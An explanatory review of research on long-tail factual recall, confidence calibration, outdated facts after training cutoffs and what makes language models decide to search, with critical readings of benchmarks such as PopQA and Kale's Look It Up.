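A fact that never changes can still be missing from a model's memory because hardly anyone wrote about it. Researchers call these long-tail facts because a few subjects attract most of the writing, while a long tail of others get very little. Models often give confident false answers about them, apparently because they recognise the name in the question, even though they may not have learned the fact.

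### PopQA and popularity thresholds

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, tested how much a model's memory of a fact depends on the fame of its subject. They built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, from facts in the public database Wikidata. The questions used 16 templates, such as "Who was the director of" followed by a film title. Companies often keep their training data secret, so the researchers could not count how often each subject appeared in it. They used the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page as a substitute.

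The ten models Mallen and colleagues tested are long obsolete. The best, a version of GPT-3, answered 35% of all the questions correctly from memory, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least-viewed subjects. GPT-Neo 20B, a smaller model, scored 25% and 16%. These figures imply that the two models scored roughly 41% and 29% on the other 10,000 questions, so the larger model led by about 12 points on the better-known subjects but by only three on the least-viewed. Mallen and colleagues concluded that building larger models would not make recall of obscure facts much more reliable.

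Some of the correct answers were probably guesses. A model can often infer a country from the sound of a name, and "red" is a good guess for a colour. Accuracy on questions about countries was high and barely depended on page views. Answers to questions about directors, authors and occupations are harder to guess, and the larger models did much better on these questions when the subject was well known.

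Searching helped most with obscure subjects. When the researchers added the top paragraph from a Wikipedia search, GPT-3's overall score rose by seven points. The search corrected a wrong answer on 17% of the questions and made a correct answer wrong on 10%. The paragraph contained the right answer in 88% of the corrected cases but only 14% of the worsened ones. For example, GPT-3 correctly named Sanjay Leela Bhansali as the director of the film *Black* without the search. When the search returned a page about a director called Noel Black, GPT-3 changed its answer to him.

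Mallen and colleagues therefore tried searching only when the subject's page views fell below a threshold. They set a separate threshold for each type of question, choosing the values that gave the best accuracy on three-quarters of PopQA and testing them on the rest. The best version scored 46.5%, 5.3 points above the best system that treated every question alike. That version also had GPT-3 write background paragraphs, so the threshold was not its only advantage over plain memory. With a keyword search, GPT-3 needed to search on only 40% of the questions. The smallest models had to search on nearly all of them, because they seldom answered better from memory than with search results.

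This rule doesn't use the model's confidence, so overconfidence can't make it fail, as it can when a model searches only after answering "uncertain". But using the rule requires identifying the subject of each question. PopQA provides the subject. Real users write less tidily, which is one reason Wu and colleagues tested models on subjects from real chat logs.

The threshold also measures the subject's fame, and a famous subject can have obscure facts. Conversely, *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* (Maekawa et al., 2024) found that models can retain commonly mentioned facts about less common subjects. A model that used page views to decide when to search would search needlessly for those facts and skip the search for an obscure fact about a celebrity.

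### A signal for familiar names

Models can make the same mistake as the threshold. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how this happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They invented a person, Michael Batkin, and gave the model "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without chat formatting, and it continued with "Pickleball". In ordinary text such a sentence nearly always ends with a sport, so training on text rewards a guess. When a user asked about Batkin's sport in a chat, the model apologised and said it could find no record of him.

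To find out what stopped the guess, the researchers built a more readable copy of part of the model. Its components, called features, often correspond to a single idea, such as a person or a sport. By following the influence of one feature on another, they arrived at this account:

1. Any question in a chat activates features that favour declining to answer. This is the model's default.
2. A name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen that default.
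3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, also activates features for what the model has learned about him. These in turn activate "known entity" and "known answer" features.
4. The "known" features suppress the ones that favour declining, and the model answers "Basketball".

The researchers then tested this explanation by changing the strength of features in the real model as it processed a question. When they turned up the "known" features for Batkin, Claude stopped declining and named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they turned those features down for Jordan, Claude sometimes gave a word like "Hypothetical" instead of a sport. The features therefore affect whether the model answers, and can make it answer even when it doesn't know the answer.

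The same features were involved in an error that Claude made without any interference. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper in his field that he did not write. His name had activated some of the "known" features, though more weakly than Jordan's did. When the researchers suppressed them strongly, Claude declined to answer. It also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers and less famous than Karpathy, but it invented one when they turned the "known" features up.

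In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found similar internal signals in other models that distinguish known from unknown names. By adjusting these signals, they could make a chat model refuse questions about known subjects or invent details about unknown ones. They had found the signals in the model before chat training, which suggests that chat training put an existing mechanism to a new use.

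This account is incomplete. Turning up the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan, and the other changes had to be very large compared with the features' normal strength. The method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Claude also had no search tool in these examples, so it could only choose between answering and declining. A familiar name probably discourages searching in the same way, since a model has little reason to look up an answer it treats as known, but the experiment did not test this.

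### The occupation of Lothrop Stoddard

Kim's *When Should LLMs Search?*, a set of slides for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, includes a question much like PopQA's: "What is Lothrop Stoddard's occupation?" The answer from memory is wrong, while the answer with a search is "writer / journalist".

Stoddard, an American journalist and historian who died in 1950, is remembered mainly for promoting eugenics and for his 1920 book *The Rising Tide of Color Against White World-Supremacy*. A model's training data probably mentions him often in discussions of racism in the 1920s and much less often in connection with his occupation. The model may therefore associate his name strongly with the book and the ideas, but only weakly with journalism.

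If the mechanism in Claude applies here, the familiar name suppresses the default refusal, and the model answers with an occupation that fits what it associates with Stoddard. The slides do not give the wrong answer, but "politician" or "biologist", for example, would fit and would look reasonable to a user who knew roughly who Stoddard was.

A search easily finds the occupation of an obscure person with a rare name, because few other people share the name and the first line of almost any biography gives the occupation. Searching is riskier when the name is common. On a PopQA question, GPT-3 answered correctly without a search that Michael Shelley was a singer-songwriter, but answered wrongly when the search returned a mathematician with the same name.

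Questions like this are also hard to grade. "Historian" is a fair description of Stoddard, but a strict grader looking for "writer" or "journalist" would reject it. Some of the errors on occupation questions are therefore probably disagreements about the label.

### How confident the wrong answers are

PopQA's first experiments measured accuracy but not confidence. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) examined both in *Popular but Wrong*, using questions about film directors, song performers and basketball players' birthplaces. They measured confidence as the average probability that a model assigned to each piece of its answer as it wrote. Across six models, confidence in wrong answers averaged 76.5%.

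In 40% to 70% of its errors, depending on the type of question, ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) named a person or place that was better known than the right answer. In others, it named something that appears alongside the subject more often than the right answer does, such as a film's producer instead of its director. When the question was about a director, though, the typical wrong answer was less famous than the typical right one, with Wikipedia pages in five languages rather than 21.

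When asked about films and songs, models were more confident in a wrong answer if many Wikipedia articles mentioned it together with the subject. This held equally for the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, so making that model larger did not help. The pattern mostly disappeared for players' birthplaces, perhaps because few articles mention a player and a birthplace together.

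When a model is confidently wrong about an obscure subject, the right answer is usually far down its ranking of possible answers. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined wrong answers to which models had given a probability of at least 95%, and checked where the first word or word fragment of the right answer ranked. On PopQA, its median rank was 42nd for Mistral-7B and 16th for Qwen-8B. For more than a third of Mistral's errors, it was not in the top 100. Taking the model's second or third choice would seldom have corrected these errors, but a search might have.

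### Newer models

The best recent models remember far more about obscure subjects than PopQA's results suggested. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and distinguished storing a fact from being able to recall it.

To test storage, they gave a model the article's text up to the point where the fact appeared, and asked it to supply the missing name, date or place. To test recall, they asked four questions without the article. Two ran in the reverse direction, such as asking which band first played at a given club instead of where the band first played. A model passed only if it got each of the four right in most of its attempts. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro:

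| | Facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages | Facts from the most-viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Recalled immediately, if stored | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Recalled after thinking, if stored | 83.4% | 95.9% |

Thinking, in which a model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, shrank the gap in recall between obscure and well-known subjects from about 21 points to 12.5. This matters for products that give free users a fast model, as ChatGPT does, because answering immediately reduces recall most on obscure subjects.

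These scores are not comparable with the 19% that GPT-3 got on PopQA's most obscure questions, because Calderon and colleagues say their facts are relatively prominent, and many of PopQA's are probably more obscure. Even so, the prediction that larger models would hardly improve on obscure facts now looks too pessimistic. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not stored fell from 85% in the smallest version to 23% in the largest.

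When the models in this test failed to recall a fact, they mostly gave false answers. Fewer than 5% of all responses were partial, were too vague to check, or didn't attempt an answer. The models were instructed to give only a concise answer, which discourages them from saying that they don't know, so they may abstain more often in ordinary chats.

The gap between obscure and familiar subjects varies among recent models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tested two models on 600 subjects, measuring each subject's popularity by its number of Wikidata statements. DeepSeek V3.2 was correct on 37% of the facts it gave about the least popular group and 48% for the most popular. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy stayed between 43% and 46%, but it recalled only about 9% of the facts it could have given, even for the best-known subjects.

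It is less clear whether models' confidence now falls when a subject is obscure. Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that current commercial models are still overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. If obscure questions are like other hard questions, this implies that models are overconfident about obscure subjects, but the finding concerns difficulty in general.

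Two studies that did sort their results by popularity found that confidence hardly moved, though neither used ordinary questions:

- *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had models recommend Amazon products and checked whether the products existed in the catalogue. Between customers seeking popular items and those seeking obscure ones, the share that existed fell from 50% to 40% for Claude and from 52% to 28% for Mistral. Their stated confidence was essentially unchanged.
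- *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) used multiple-choice questions. Confidence stayed between 54% and 59% however famous the chosen name was, while accuracy fell from 45% for the least famous choices to 3% for the most famous. A score of 3% is far worse than guessing, so the test probably made famous names wrong on purpose. Its results show how strongly fame attracts models, and they say little about how often this causes errors in normal use.

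The accuracy gap has therefore narrowed in the strongest models, especially when they think before answering. The evidence does not show that their confidence now predicts their remaining errors any better.

### Unknown and half-known subjects

Some models usually decline to answer about unfamiliar names, as we would expect if familiarity is what suppresses refusals, but others often treat such names as real. Jung and Gonen (2026) invented more than 60,000 terms and names for *PhantomBench*, such as "Battle for Wagner", and checked that none appeared in a collection of over two trillion words and word fragments. Llama 3.1 8B treated the inventions as real in 7.3% of its replies and Qwen 2.5 in 9.1%, compared with 33.9% for Mistral and 73.3% for Gemma 3.

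Across the six main models, the rate was 16.2% for questions about whether the thing existed and 33.4% for questions about what it meant, which presuppose that it exists. Familiar words may also contribute, since "Battle for" and "Wagner" are both common in real text even though the combination is not.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found that errors about well-known subjects can be harder to detect than errors about unknown ones. They asked two small models to complete about 12,000 factual statements. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's prediction changed. A large change meant that the error came from something the model had learned about the subject, as when it completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because Obama and Chicago often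 appear together. A small change meant that the answer had little to do with the subject.

For Llama 3 8B, the results varied with the subject's Wikipedia page views:

| Subject's popularity | Correct | Wrong, drawn from a learned association | Wrong, little to do with the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

The model made twice as many errors on the obscure subjects, but its confidence helped identify most of them. When a correct answer was paired with an error that had little to do with the subject, the model gave the correct answer the higher probability 86% of the time. For errors drawn from a learned association, the figure was 49%, no better than chance. Page views gave a similar result for those errors, at 48%, so a popularity threshold would not catch them either. The method for sorting errors contributes to this result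 because it selects errors that depend on the subject's name as strongly as correct answers do.

Training the model to decline had the same weakness. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama on examples where its wrong answers had little to do with the subject, and it then declined 82% of new questions of that kind. But it declined only 28% of the questions on which it had followed a misleading association, about the same rate as for questions it had previously answered correctly (29.5%). Training it directly on the misleading associations raised the rate for those questions only to 33%.

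*Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) reports a more optimistic result: models carry an internal signal for whether they are about to recall a particular fact correctly, separate from whether they know the name. The two findings may be compatible. In Cheang and colleagues' data, errors that had little to do with the subject outnumbered the others by about five to one, so a signal that worked only on those would still look good on the whole set. Their best internal measure ranked the correct answer above a misleading association 69% of the time, so the model does contain some information about these errors.

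A rule for when to search probably works worst on half-known subjects, where a model has learned enough to produce a plausible answer but not the fact in question. Models make more mistakes on unknown subjects, but low confidence or a low page count can often trigger a search on those.

One partial remedy is to check how often the subject and the proposed answer appear together. Ni and colleagues tested this by counting the Wikipedia articles that mention both. The count separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model's confidence did for films (88% sorted correctly, against 82%) and songs (87% against 81%), but worse for birthplaces (62% against 69%). The model's own estimates of popularity were less useful than real counts. However, a system has to search an outside collection of documents to get real counts, and it could then fetch the documents too.

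## Commercial models asked who holds an office now

A model can learn who holds an office from many reliable pages and still answer wrongly because someone else has taken over since its training cutoff. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested how often commercial models with a search tool use it in such cases. The first version, from November 2025, covered GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. A revision in August 2026 added two larger models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The figures below come from the revision unless stated otherwise.

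### Fixed facts and changed facts

Kale used two sets of questions. The first contains 783 questions about fixed facts from before the models' cutoffs, such as who was president of Mozambique in 1996, so a model could in principle answer them all from memory. Kale took them from an existing collection of 1,248 questions, after removing duplicates, ambiguous questions and any that needed more than one lookup.

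For the second set, two annotators picked 357 of those questions about an office, a role or something else likely to change. A language model rewrote them in the present tense, removing the dates and adding words such as "currently" where they fitted. For example, a question about who ran a company in 2021 became a question about who runs it now. Kale checked the answers against news reports and Wikipedia's revision histories, and kept the 288 questions whose answers had changed since the cutoff.

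Each model could search up to twice per question, but the instructions did not mention searching. These are the results for the 288 changed facts:

| Model | Questions not searched | Miss rate | Correct overall | Share of errors made without a search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 36 | 12.5% | 68.4% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26 | 9.0% | 60.8% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 23 | 8.0% | 71.4% | 28% |
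| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 6.3% | 66.2% | 18% |

Every answer had changed since the cutoff, so the models needed to search on every question. Their miss rate is the share of questions on which they did not search. None of the answers they gave without searching was correct.

Some of those answers may have been abstentions, because the grader required an exact match and would have marked "I don't know" as wrong. The counts in the table are therefore upper limits on the number of wrongly skipped searches. Abstentions were probably rare, since the instructions asked for only an answer and a confidence score.

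Most of the errors came after a search. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) gives an example from a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The model ran one search, opened none of the pages it found, and confirmed that Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive, though Enrique Lores had replaced him five months earlier.

The miss rates don't measure how often users who ask about an office get a false answer, because Kale left out offices that had not changed hands. If a tenth of the offices people ask about had changed hands since the cutoff, and GPT-5 mini skipped the search on 12.5% of those, at most 1.25% of its answers would be false for this reason. But the miss rate could be higher in ordinary use, because many of Kale's questions contained a word like "currently", which people often leave out.

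The figures are also rough. Kale dates all the experiments in the revision to August 2026, but the figures for GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 are identical to those in the first version. They probably date from 2025, since new tests on the live web would be unlikely to give exactly the same results. For GPT-5, one set of figures implies 352 searches on the changed facts and another gives 439. The two larger models have lower miss rates, but these discrepancies make it hard to say how much lower.

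### How well the models chose on fixed facts

The models were much better at deciding whether to skip a search when the question was about a fixed fact. Kale reports that when they answered one of the 783 questions without searching, they were right between 79% and 94% of the time, depending on the model.

For three of the four models, the detailed counts on this set do not match the stated accuracy, so they can't support a miss rate. The counts for Haiku 4.5 do match:

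| Haiku 4.5 with search switched off | Questions | Searched when search was available |
|---|---|---|
| Correct from memory | 324 | 243 (75%) |
| Wrong from memory | 459 | 438 (95%) |

Haiku's miss rate on fixed facts was therefore about 5%, roughly half its rate on changed facts. It achieved this partly by searching on most questions, including 243 it could answer from memory. But it searched more often when its memory was wrong, so it had some ability to identify which answers needed checking.

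Kale did not design the two sets for direct comparison, and they differ in more than whether the answer had changed. The difference in miss rates is still striking because the questions about changed facts were worded to show that the user wanted current information, which should have made the need to search more obvious.

### Searching when confidence is low

Kale also asked the models to state their confidence, from 0 to 1, in each answer about a fixed fact. A developer could then have a model search only when its confidence falls below a chosen threshold. In the first version of the study, this rule did better than searching at random but worse than a perfect choice of which questions to search. The revision leaves out that comparison, but Kale still describes confidence as a useful though imperfect signal.

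Kale measured how well calibrated these scores were using expected calibration error. This metric groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the groups, so zero means perfect calibration.

| Model | Calibration error, search off | Calibration error, search available | Accuracy, search off | Accuracy, search available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
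| GPT-5 mini | 0.10 | 0.27 | 52.3% | 84.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 41.4% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 75.5% | 90.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 73.1% | 86.8% |

Search made all four models more accurate, but their calibration got worse. Kale concludes that access to search made them overconfident.

If Kale used the usual formula for calibration error, either the models were underconfident about many correct answers or some of the figures are wrong. Sonnet 4.6 was right on 86.8% of the questions when search was available. Even if it had claimed 100% confidence every time, it would have been overconfident by only 13 points, but its calibration error was 21 points. The figures for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini have the same problem.

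All four models were better calibrated with search switched off than with it on, so a developer could first ask for an answer and a confidence score without search, then search only if the score was low. This would require an extra call to the model for every question that was then searched.

The larger limitation is that Kale tested the threshold only on fixed facts. A model's uncertainty about a fixed fact can reflect gaps in what it learned, but a fact that changed after training may leave no such gap.

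### Why models are confident about changed facts

A model trained on text up to the end of 2025 would have learned from many pages that Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive. Those pages were all correct when written, so nothing the model had learned would suggest that the answer might be wrong.

In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) measured this confidence in six small models that anyone can download. They asked the models who held posts such as head of government or coach of a football club, and who owned particular companies. They compared each answer with a dated list of everyone who had held the position.

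Their measure of uncertainty was entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one continuation and high when it spreads the probability over many. Average entropy was 1.12 for correct answers about unchanged facts, 1.99 for outdated answers and 2.93 for invented ones. The models were therefore somewhat less sure of outdated answers than of correct ones, but the two groups overlapped heavily:

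- A filter that flagged only the most uncertain answers, using the 80th percentile of entropy as its threshold, missed 55% of the outdated ones.
- The models were more confident in 31% of the outdated answers than in the median correct answer.

Asking the same question several times doesn't solve the problem because, as Elbadry and colleagues explain, a model tends to give the same outdated name each time. Repetition can expose invented answers, which often vary.

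The outdated answers in these figures named people who had left the post before the model's cutoff, such as Thomas Tuchel as coach of Paris Saint-Germain, so the training data probably contained some evidence of the change. A model may be even more confident when it names the person who held the post at the cutoff, since its training data contains no later name.

Elbadry and colleagues also trained a simple detector to identify changed facts from the models' internal activity. It ranked a changed fact above an unchanged one 83% to 95% of the time, depending on the model, while detectors based on uncertainty did little better than chance. A model can't contain a record of something that happened after its training, so the detector may be picking up signs that a fact was likely to change. When the researchers removed one version of this signal from four of the models, most answers stayed the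 same, which suggests that the models made little use of it. The six models had 2 to 9 billion parameters, and the researchers did not test whether the result holds for large commercial models.

### How long facts last

Even if a model perfectly recalls who held a post at its training cutoff, its answer about who holds it now should carry some uncertainty. Suppose football coaches stay for an average of two years and are equally likely to leave at any time. One year after the cutoff, the chance that a given coach is still in the job is *e*<sup>−1/2</sup>, or about 61%. For a post that people hold for an average of eight years, it is *e*<sup>−1/8</sup>, or about 88%. Fixed terms and scheduled elections would change the calculation, but the model would still need a rough estimate of how long such facts stay true and of how much time has passed.

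Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, built a system on this principle. It predicted how long each fact would last and lowered confidence in the answer if more time than that had passed since training. They tested it with two older question-answering systems trained on answers from 2018, using 322 questions, 157 of which had new answers by 2021. Scoring the systems against the 2021 answers instead of the 2018 ones roughly doubled their calibration error, from 0.13 to 0.26 for one and from 0.22 to 0.43 for the other. Adjusting for how long facts last cut the error by 50% to 60%.

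### Knowing the date

When they aren't told the current date, language models tend to write as if the present were close to their training cutoff. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models that had not yet had chat training. It gave them phrases such as "In 1960 there" and checked whether they continued with "was" or with a present or future verb. The year at which the models switched from the past tense was, on average, within about ten months of their cutoff.

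Telling a model the date only partly corrects this. When van Adrichem and colleagues specified a year in the prompt, models gave that year as the current one 94.6% of the time, but the year at which they switched tense shifted to match in only 1.7% of cases. A model might therefore state the date correctly and still treat its training data as current. The experiment measured verb tenses and did not test whether telling a model the date leads it to search.

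Kale's published instructions for the 288 questions did not give the date. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts*, the Claude website and apps give the model the date at the start of every conversation, but those instructions do not apply to the developer service that Kale used. Claude may therefore skip fewer of these searches in the app, where the date indicates how much time has passed.

### Recognising facts that can change

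A model can recognise that a question has an answer that can change without doubting the answer it remembers. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* using 4,757 questions, mostly from users of a chat assistant. Linguists had labelled each question by whether its answer could change.

The researchers put 400 of these questions, half with fixed answers and half with changeable ones, to GPT-4o through the ChatGPT website and recorded when it searched. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the correlation between its searches and whether the answer could change was 0.66 using the linguists' labels and 0.77 using a classifier's predictions. The correlation with uncertainty was only 0.20 to 0.36, but the uncertainty scores came from 11 other models, so GPT-4o's own uncertainty might have predicted its searches better.

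If commercial models do rely on the type of question, this would explain why Kale's models searched on most of the changed facts even though their memories gave little reason for doubt. A developer could make the behaviour more dependable by requiring a search for every question about who holds an office now, regardless of the model's confidence. This would have triggered the searches the models skipped on such questions.

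Covering every fact that can change is harder. Pletenev and colleagues trained a small classifier to identify questions whose answers change. It scored 0.91 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 0.81 for GPT-4.1. The classifier still wrongly treated "How many works has Stephen King written?" as having a fixed answer, so a system that relied on it would not search for King's latest books. It made the opposite mistake about twice as often, for example by treating the area of Liechtenstein as changeable. If the model already knew the answer, that mistake would only lead to a needless search.

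## How much the wording of a question triggers a search

Commercial models search more reliably when a question about recent facts contains a year or a word such as "latest". Pathirage and Srijomkwan found that GPT-5 mini searched on 98% of news questions with such time markers and 82% of those without. For Mistral Small, the figures were 34% and 2%. A model may therefore skip a search because of the question's wording, even though the wording doesn't change the information it has about the answer.

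### The test

The 200 news questions made up half of the test. The other half asked about common knowledge, such as which treaty regulates the trade in conventional arms. Every model answered at least 98.5% of these questions correctly from memory, so almost all searches on them were unnecessary. An ideal model would search on all the news questions and none of the others.

Pathirage and Srijomkwan tested five commercial models, but their search records are usable for only three. Their code marked Gemini 2.5 Flash as having searched on all 400 questions, whether or not it had. It recorded a search by Claude 3.5 Haiku on 124 news questions, yet Haiku abstained on 79 of those, in 31 cases giving a reason that mentioned a "future" or "fictional" date. Either the search results never reached Haiku's final answer or some of the searches never happened.

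These are the results for the other three:

| | GPT-5 mini | Grok 4 Fast | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Common-knowledge questions searched** | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| **News questions searched** | 91.5% | 90% | 20.4% |
| Correct | 77.0% | 77.5% | 19.9% |
| False | 2.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Abstained | 12.0% | 12.0% | 0% |
| **News questions not searched** | 8.5% | 10% | 79.6% |
| Correct | 5.5% | 5.5% | 22.0% |
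| False | 1.0% | 1.0% | 10.5% |
| Abstained | 2.0% | 3.5% | 47.1% |

All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave very differently. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* tested four models from 2026 on the same 1,000 prompts from real ChatGPT users, half of which had originally led ChatGPT to search. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 14% of the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 83%.

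### Skipped searches and false answers

Mistral Small skipped 152 searches, and only 20 of those (13%) led to a false answer. The share was similar for GPT-5 mini (2 of 17) and Grok (2 of 20), but those two skipped too few searches for a precise comparison.

Mistral gave fewer false answers because it abstained on 90 questions. If it had answered them and been wrong as often as in its other unsearched answers (32%), it would have given about 49 false answers instead of 20, with the same search rate. A low search rate therefore doesn't show how often a model misinforms people, because that also depends on how readily it abstains.

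The test may make skipped searches look less harmful than they are. The "not enough information" option made abstaining easier than in an ordinary chat, and the other options helped the models guess. For example, one question was about when Monster Beverage's share price had peaked in the past year, and the right answer was the latest of the four dates.

Some of the answers marked false may have been right. An AI model wrote the questions, automated checks screened them, and no person reviewed the full set. One question relied on a statement that the second season of the television series *Landman* would premiere on "Sunday, November 18, 2025", but that date was a Tuesday. GPT-5 mini and Grok each had only two unsearched answers marked false, so errors in the answer key could account for all of them.

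### Scoring abstentions

Pathirage and Srijomkwan combine these outcomes into two scores, each of which runs from −1 to 1.

The Net Awareness Score covers the news questions. A model gains a point for searching and answering correctly. It loses a point if it doesn't search and answers wrongly, abstains, or answers correctly for a reason that another AI model rates as unsound. Any other outcome scores zero, and the total is divided by the number of questions. GPT-5 mini scored 0.72, Grok 0.73 and Mistral −0.51.

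On the common-knowledge questions, the Knowledge Integrity Score rewards correct, well-reasoned answers from memory and penalises searches and abstentions. Mistral scored 0.80, slightly above the other two. A model that never searched could do just as well, so this score means little without the first.

The model loses a point for abstaining on the news questions because it had a tool that could have found the answer. When Pathirage and Srijomkwan took the tool away, they counted abstaining as the right response. Penalizing abstention makes sense from the user's point of view, since "not enough information" is an unhelpful reply from a chatbot that could have looked the answer up. But it also means that an abstention scores the same as a false answer.

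Mistral's score is negative only because abstentions are penalized. Leaving out the judgments about its reasoning, which nobody checked against human ratings, Mistral gains 38 points for successful searches and loses 20 for false answers and 90 for abstentions, giving a score of −0.38. If abstentions counted as zero, it would score +0.09. The penalty is also unfair on questions that no search could have answered, such as those that referred to "the article" without naming it.

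### Time words

After running the test, Pathirage and Srijomkwan sorted the news questions by whether they contained a year from 2024 to 2029 or one of a few terms such as "November", "recent", "latest", "current" or "today". About 58% of the news questions did, compared with one of the 200 common-knowledge questions.

| | GPT-5 mini | Grok 4 Fast | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched, with a time word | 98% | 99% | 34% |
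| Searched, without a time word | 82% | 77% | 2% |
| Searches skipped, with a time word | 2 of 117 | 1 of 117 | 71 of 108 |
| Searches skipped, without a time word | 15 of 83 | 19 of 83 | 81 of 83 |

Nearly all the searches that GPT-5 mini and Grok skipped were on questions without a time word. Of the 39 searches that Mistral made, 37 were on questions with a time word. The true effect may be larger, because the list of time words was crude. For example, the Monster Beverage question counts as having no time word, though it asks about "the past year".

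A model whose training ended before November 2025 has good reason to search when a question mentions that month. But it is a mistake to treat a missing time word as a sign that the model can answer from memory. People asking about the news often leave out the date because they assume the chatbot knows they mean now. A question about why the United States captured Maduro contains no time word, and neither does one about who runs PayPal. Because people often omit the date, the search rates that Kale measured may be higher than those in ordinary use.

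Time words don't fully explain when GPT-5 mini searched. It searched on 68 of the 83 news questions without a time word, but on at most two of the 199 common-knowledge questions without one, so something else must have helped it tell the two kinds apart.

That could have reflected which facts the model had learned in training, or other features of the wording. The news questions often contain exact figures and the names of particular companies, while the common-knowledge ones read like pub quiz questions. A better test would use questions written in the same style about news from before and after the training cutoff. If a model searched equally often on both sets, it would be responding to the style.

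### Changing only the words

The news questions with time words also differ from the others in subject and difficulty, so the comparison can't prove that the words caused the searches. Other experiments changed the wording while keeping the question the same.

Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, had people rewrite each of 600 questions from public collections twice without changing its meaning. In up to 55% of cases, at least one of the two rewrites changed one 32-billion-parameter model's decision whether to search. When questions contained spelling mistakes, models skipped a search they needed in up to 9.4% of cases.

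The 55% is higher than it would be for a single rewrite, because either of two rewrites could change the decision. Some rewrites were also garbled, such as one that began "Who was born first director of" and then named two films. Even so, that many changed decisions are hard to explain if the model searches based on what it has memorized, since rephrasing a question doesn't alter its memory.

Changing a single word in a request can change whether a model uses a tool. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of coding requests that differed only in the verb. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, used its tool when the request began with a verb like "write" and replied in ordinary text when it began with one like "discuss". The researchers kept only the pairs in which changing the verb had this effect, so the experiment doesn't show how often one word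 makes the difference. Replying in text is also a reasonable way to handle a request to discuss something.

Instructions that describe a tool and the format for using it make a model likely to use it on any real task. With a neutral request, Qwen3-8B started a tool call with an average probability of 85%. Verbs like "discuss" activated features inside the model that suppressed this tendency, and the probability fell to 0.4%. This resembles the way a familiar name suppresses Claude's default of declining to answer.

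Gong and colleagues measured the difference in internal activity between the two kinds of coding request, then applied it to requests for web searches, adjusting only its strength. Adding the difference made the model search on all 100 requests where it otherwise would not have, and subtracting it prevented a search on all 100 where it otherwise would have. This model can therefore start or stop searching without any change in the information it has about the subject.

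### How a model could learn to rely on such cues

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train models to use tools. The model tries many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the model can learn the wrong reason to search.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Spurious Tool Use* that a meaningless label on a question can trigger a search. They trained a small model that could search the web or run code on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems, and added a label to the factual ones. One such label looked like a reference to a web index. When they put it on grade-school maths problems, which don't need a search, the model searched on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% of the unlabelled ones.

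Time words such as "latest" could work in a similar way. If most training questions that need a search contain one, a model can be rewarded for searching whenever a time word appears, without learning to recognise when it lacks the answer. In a version of the experiment with another label, the habit appeared when at least 80% of the labelled training questions were factual, and largely vanished at 70%. Developers might weaken a habit based on time words by including more training questions that contain them but don't need a search.

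This is only a possible explanation. Yang and colleagues studied needless searches and did not test whether leaving out the label made the model skip useful ones. They also ran each version of the training only once. Penalizing each tool call that another model judged unnecessary almost eliminated the needless searches, but it would not directly correct skipped ones.

### Instructions about searching

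The models other than GPT-5 mini were told to search only for current information or obscure facts. This instruction could have made time words matter more for them, since it gives current information as a reason to search. It can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 mini responded to time words without it. It also can't fully explain Mistral's low search rate, because Grok received the same instruction and still searched on 90% of the news questions.

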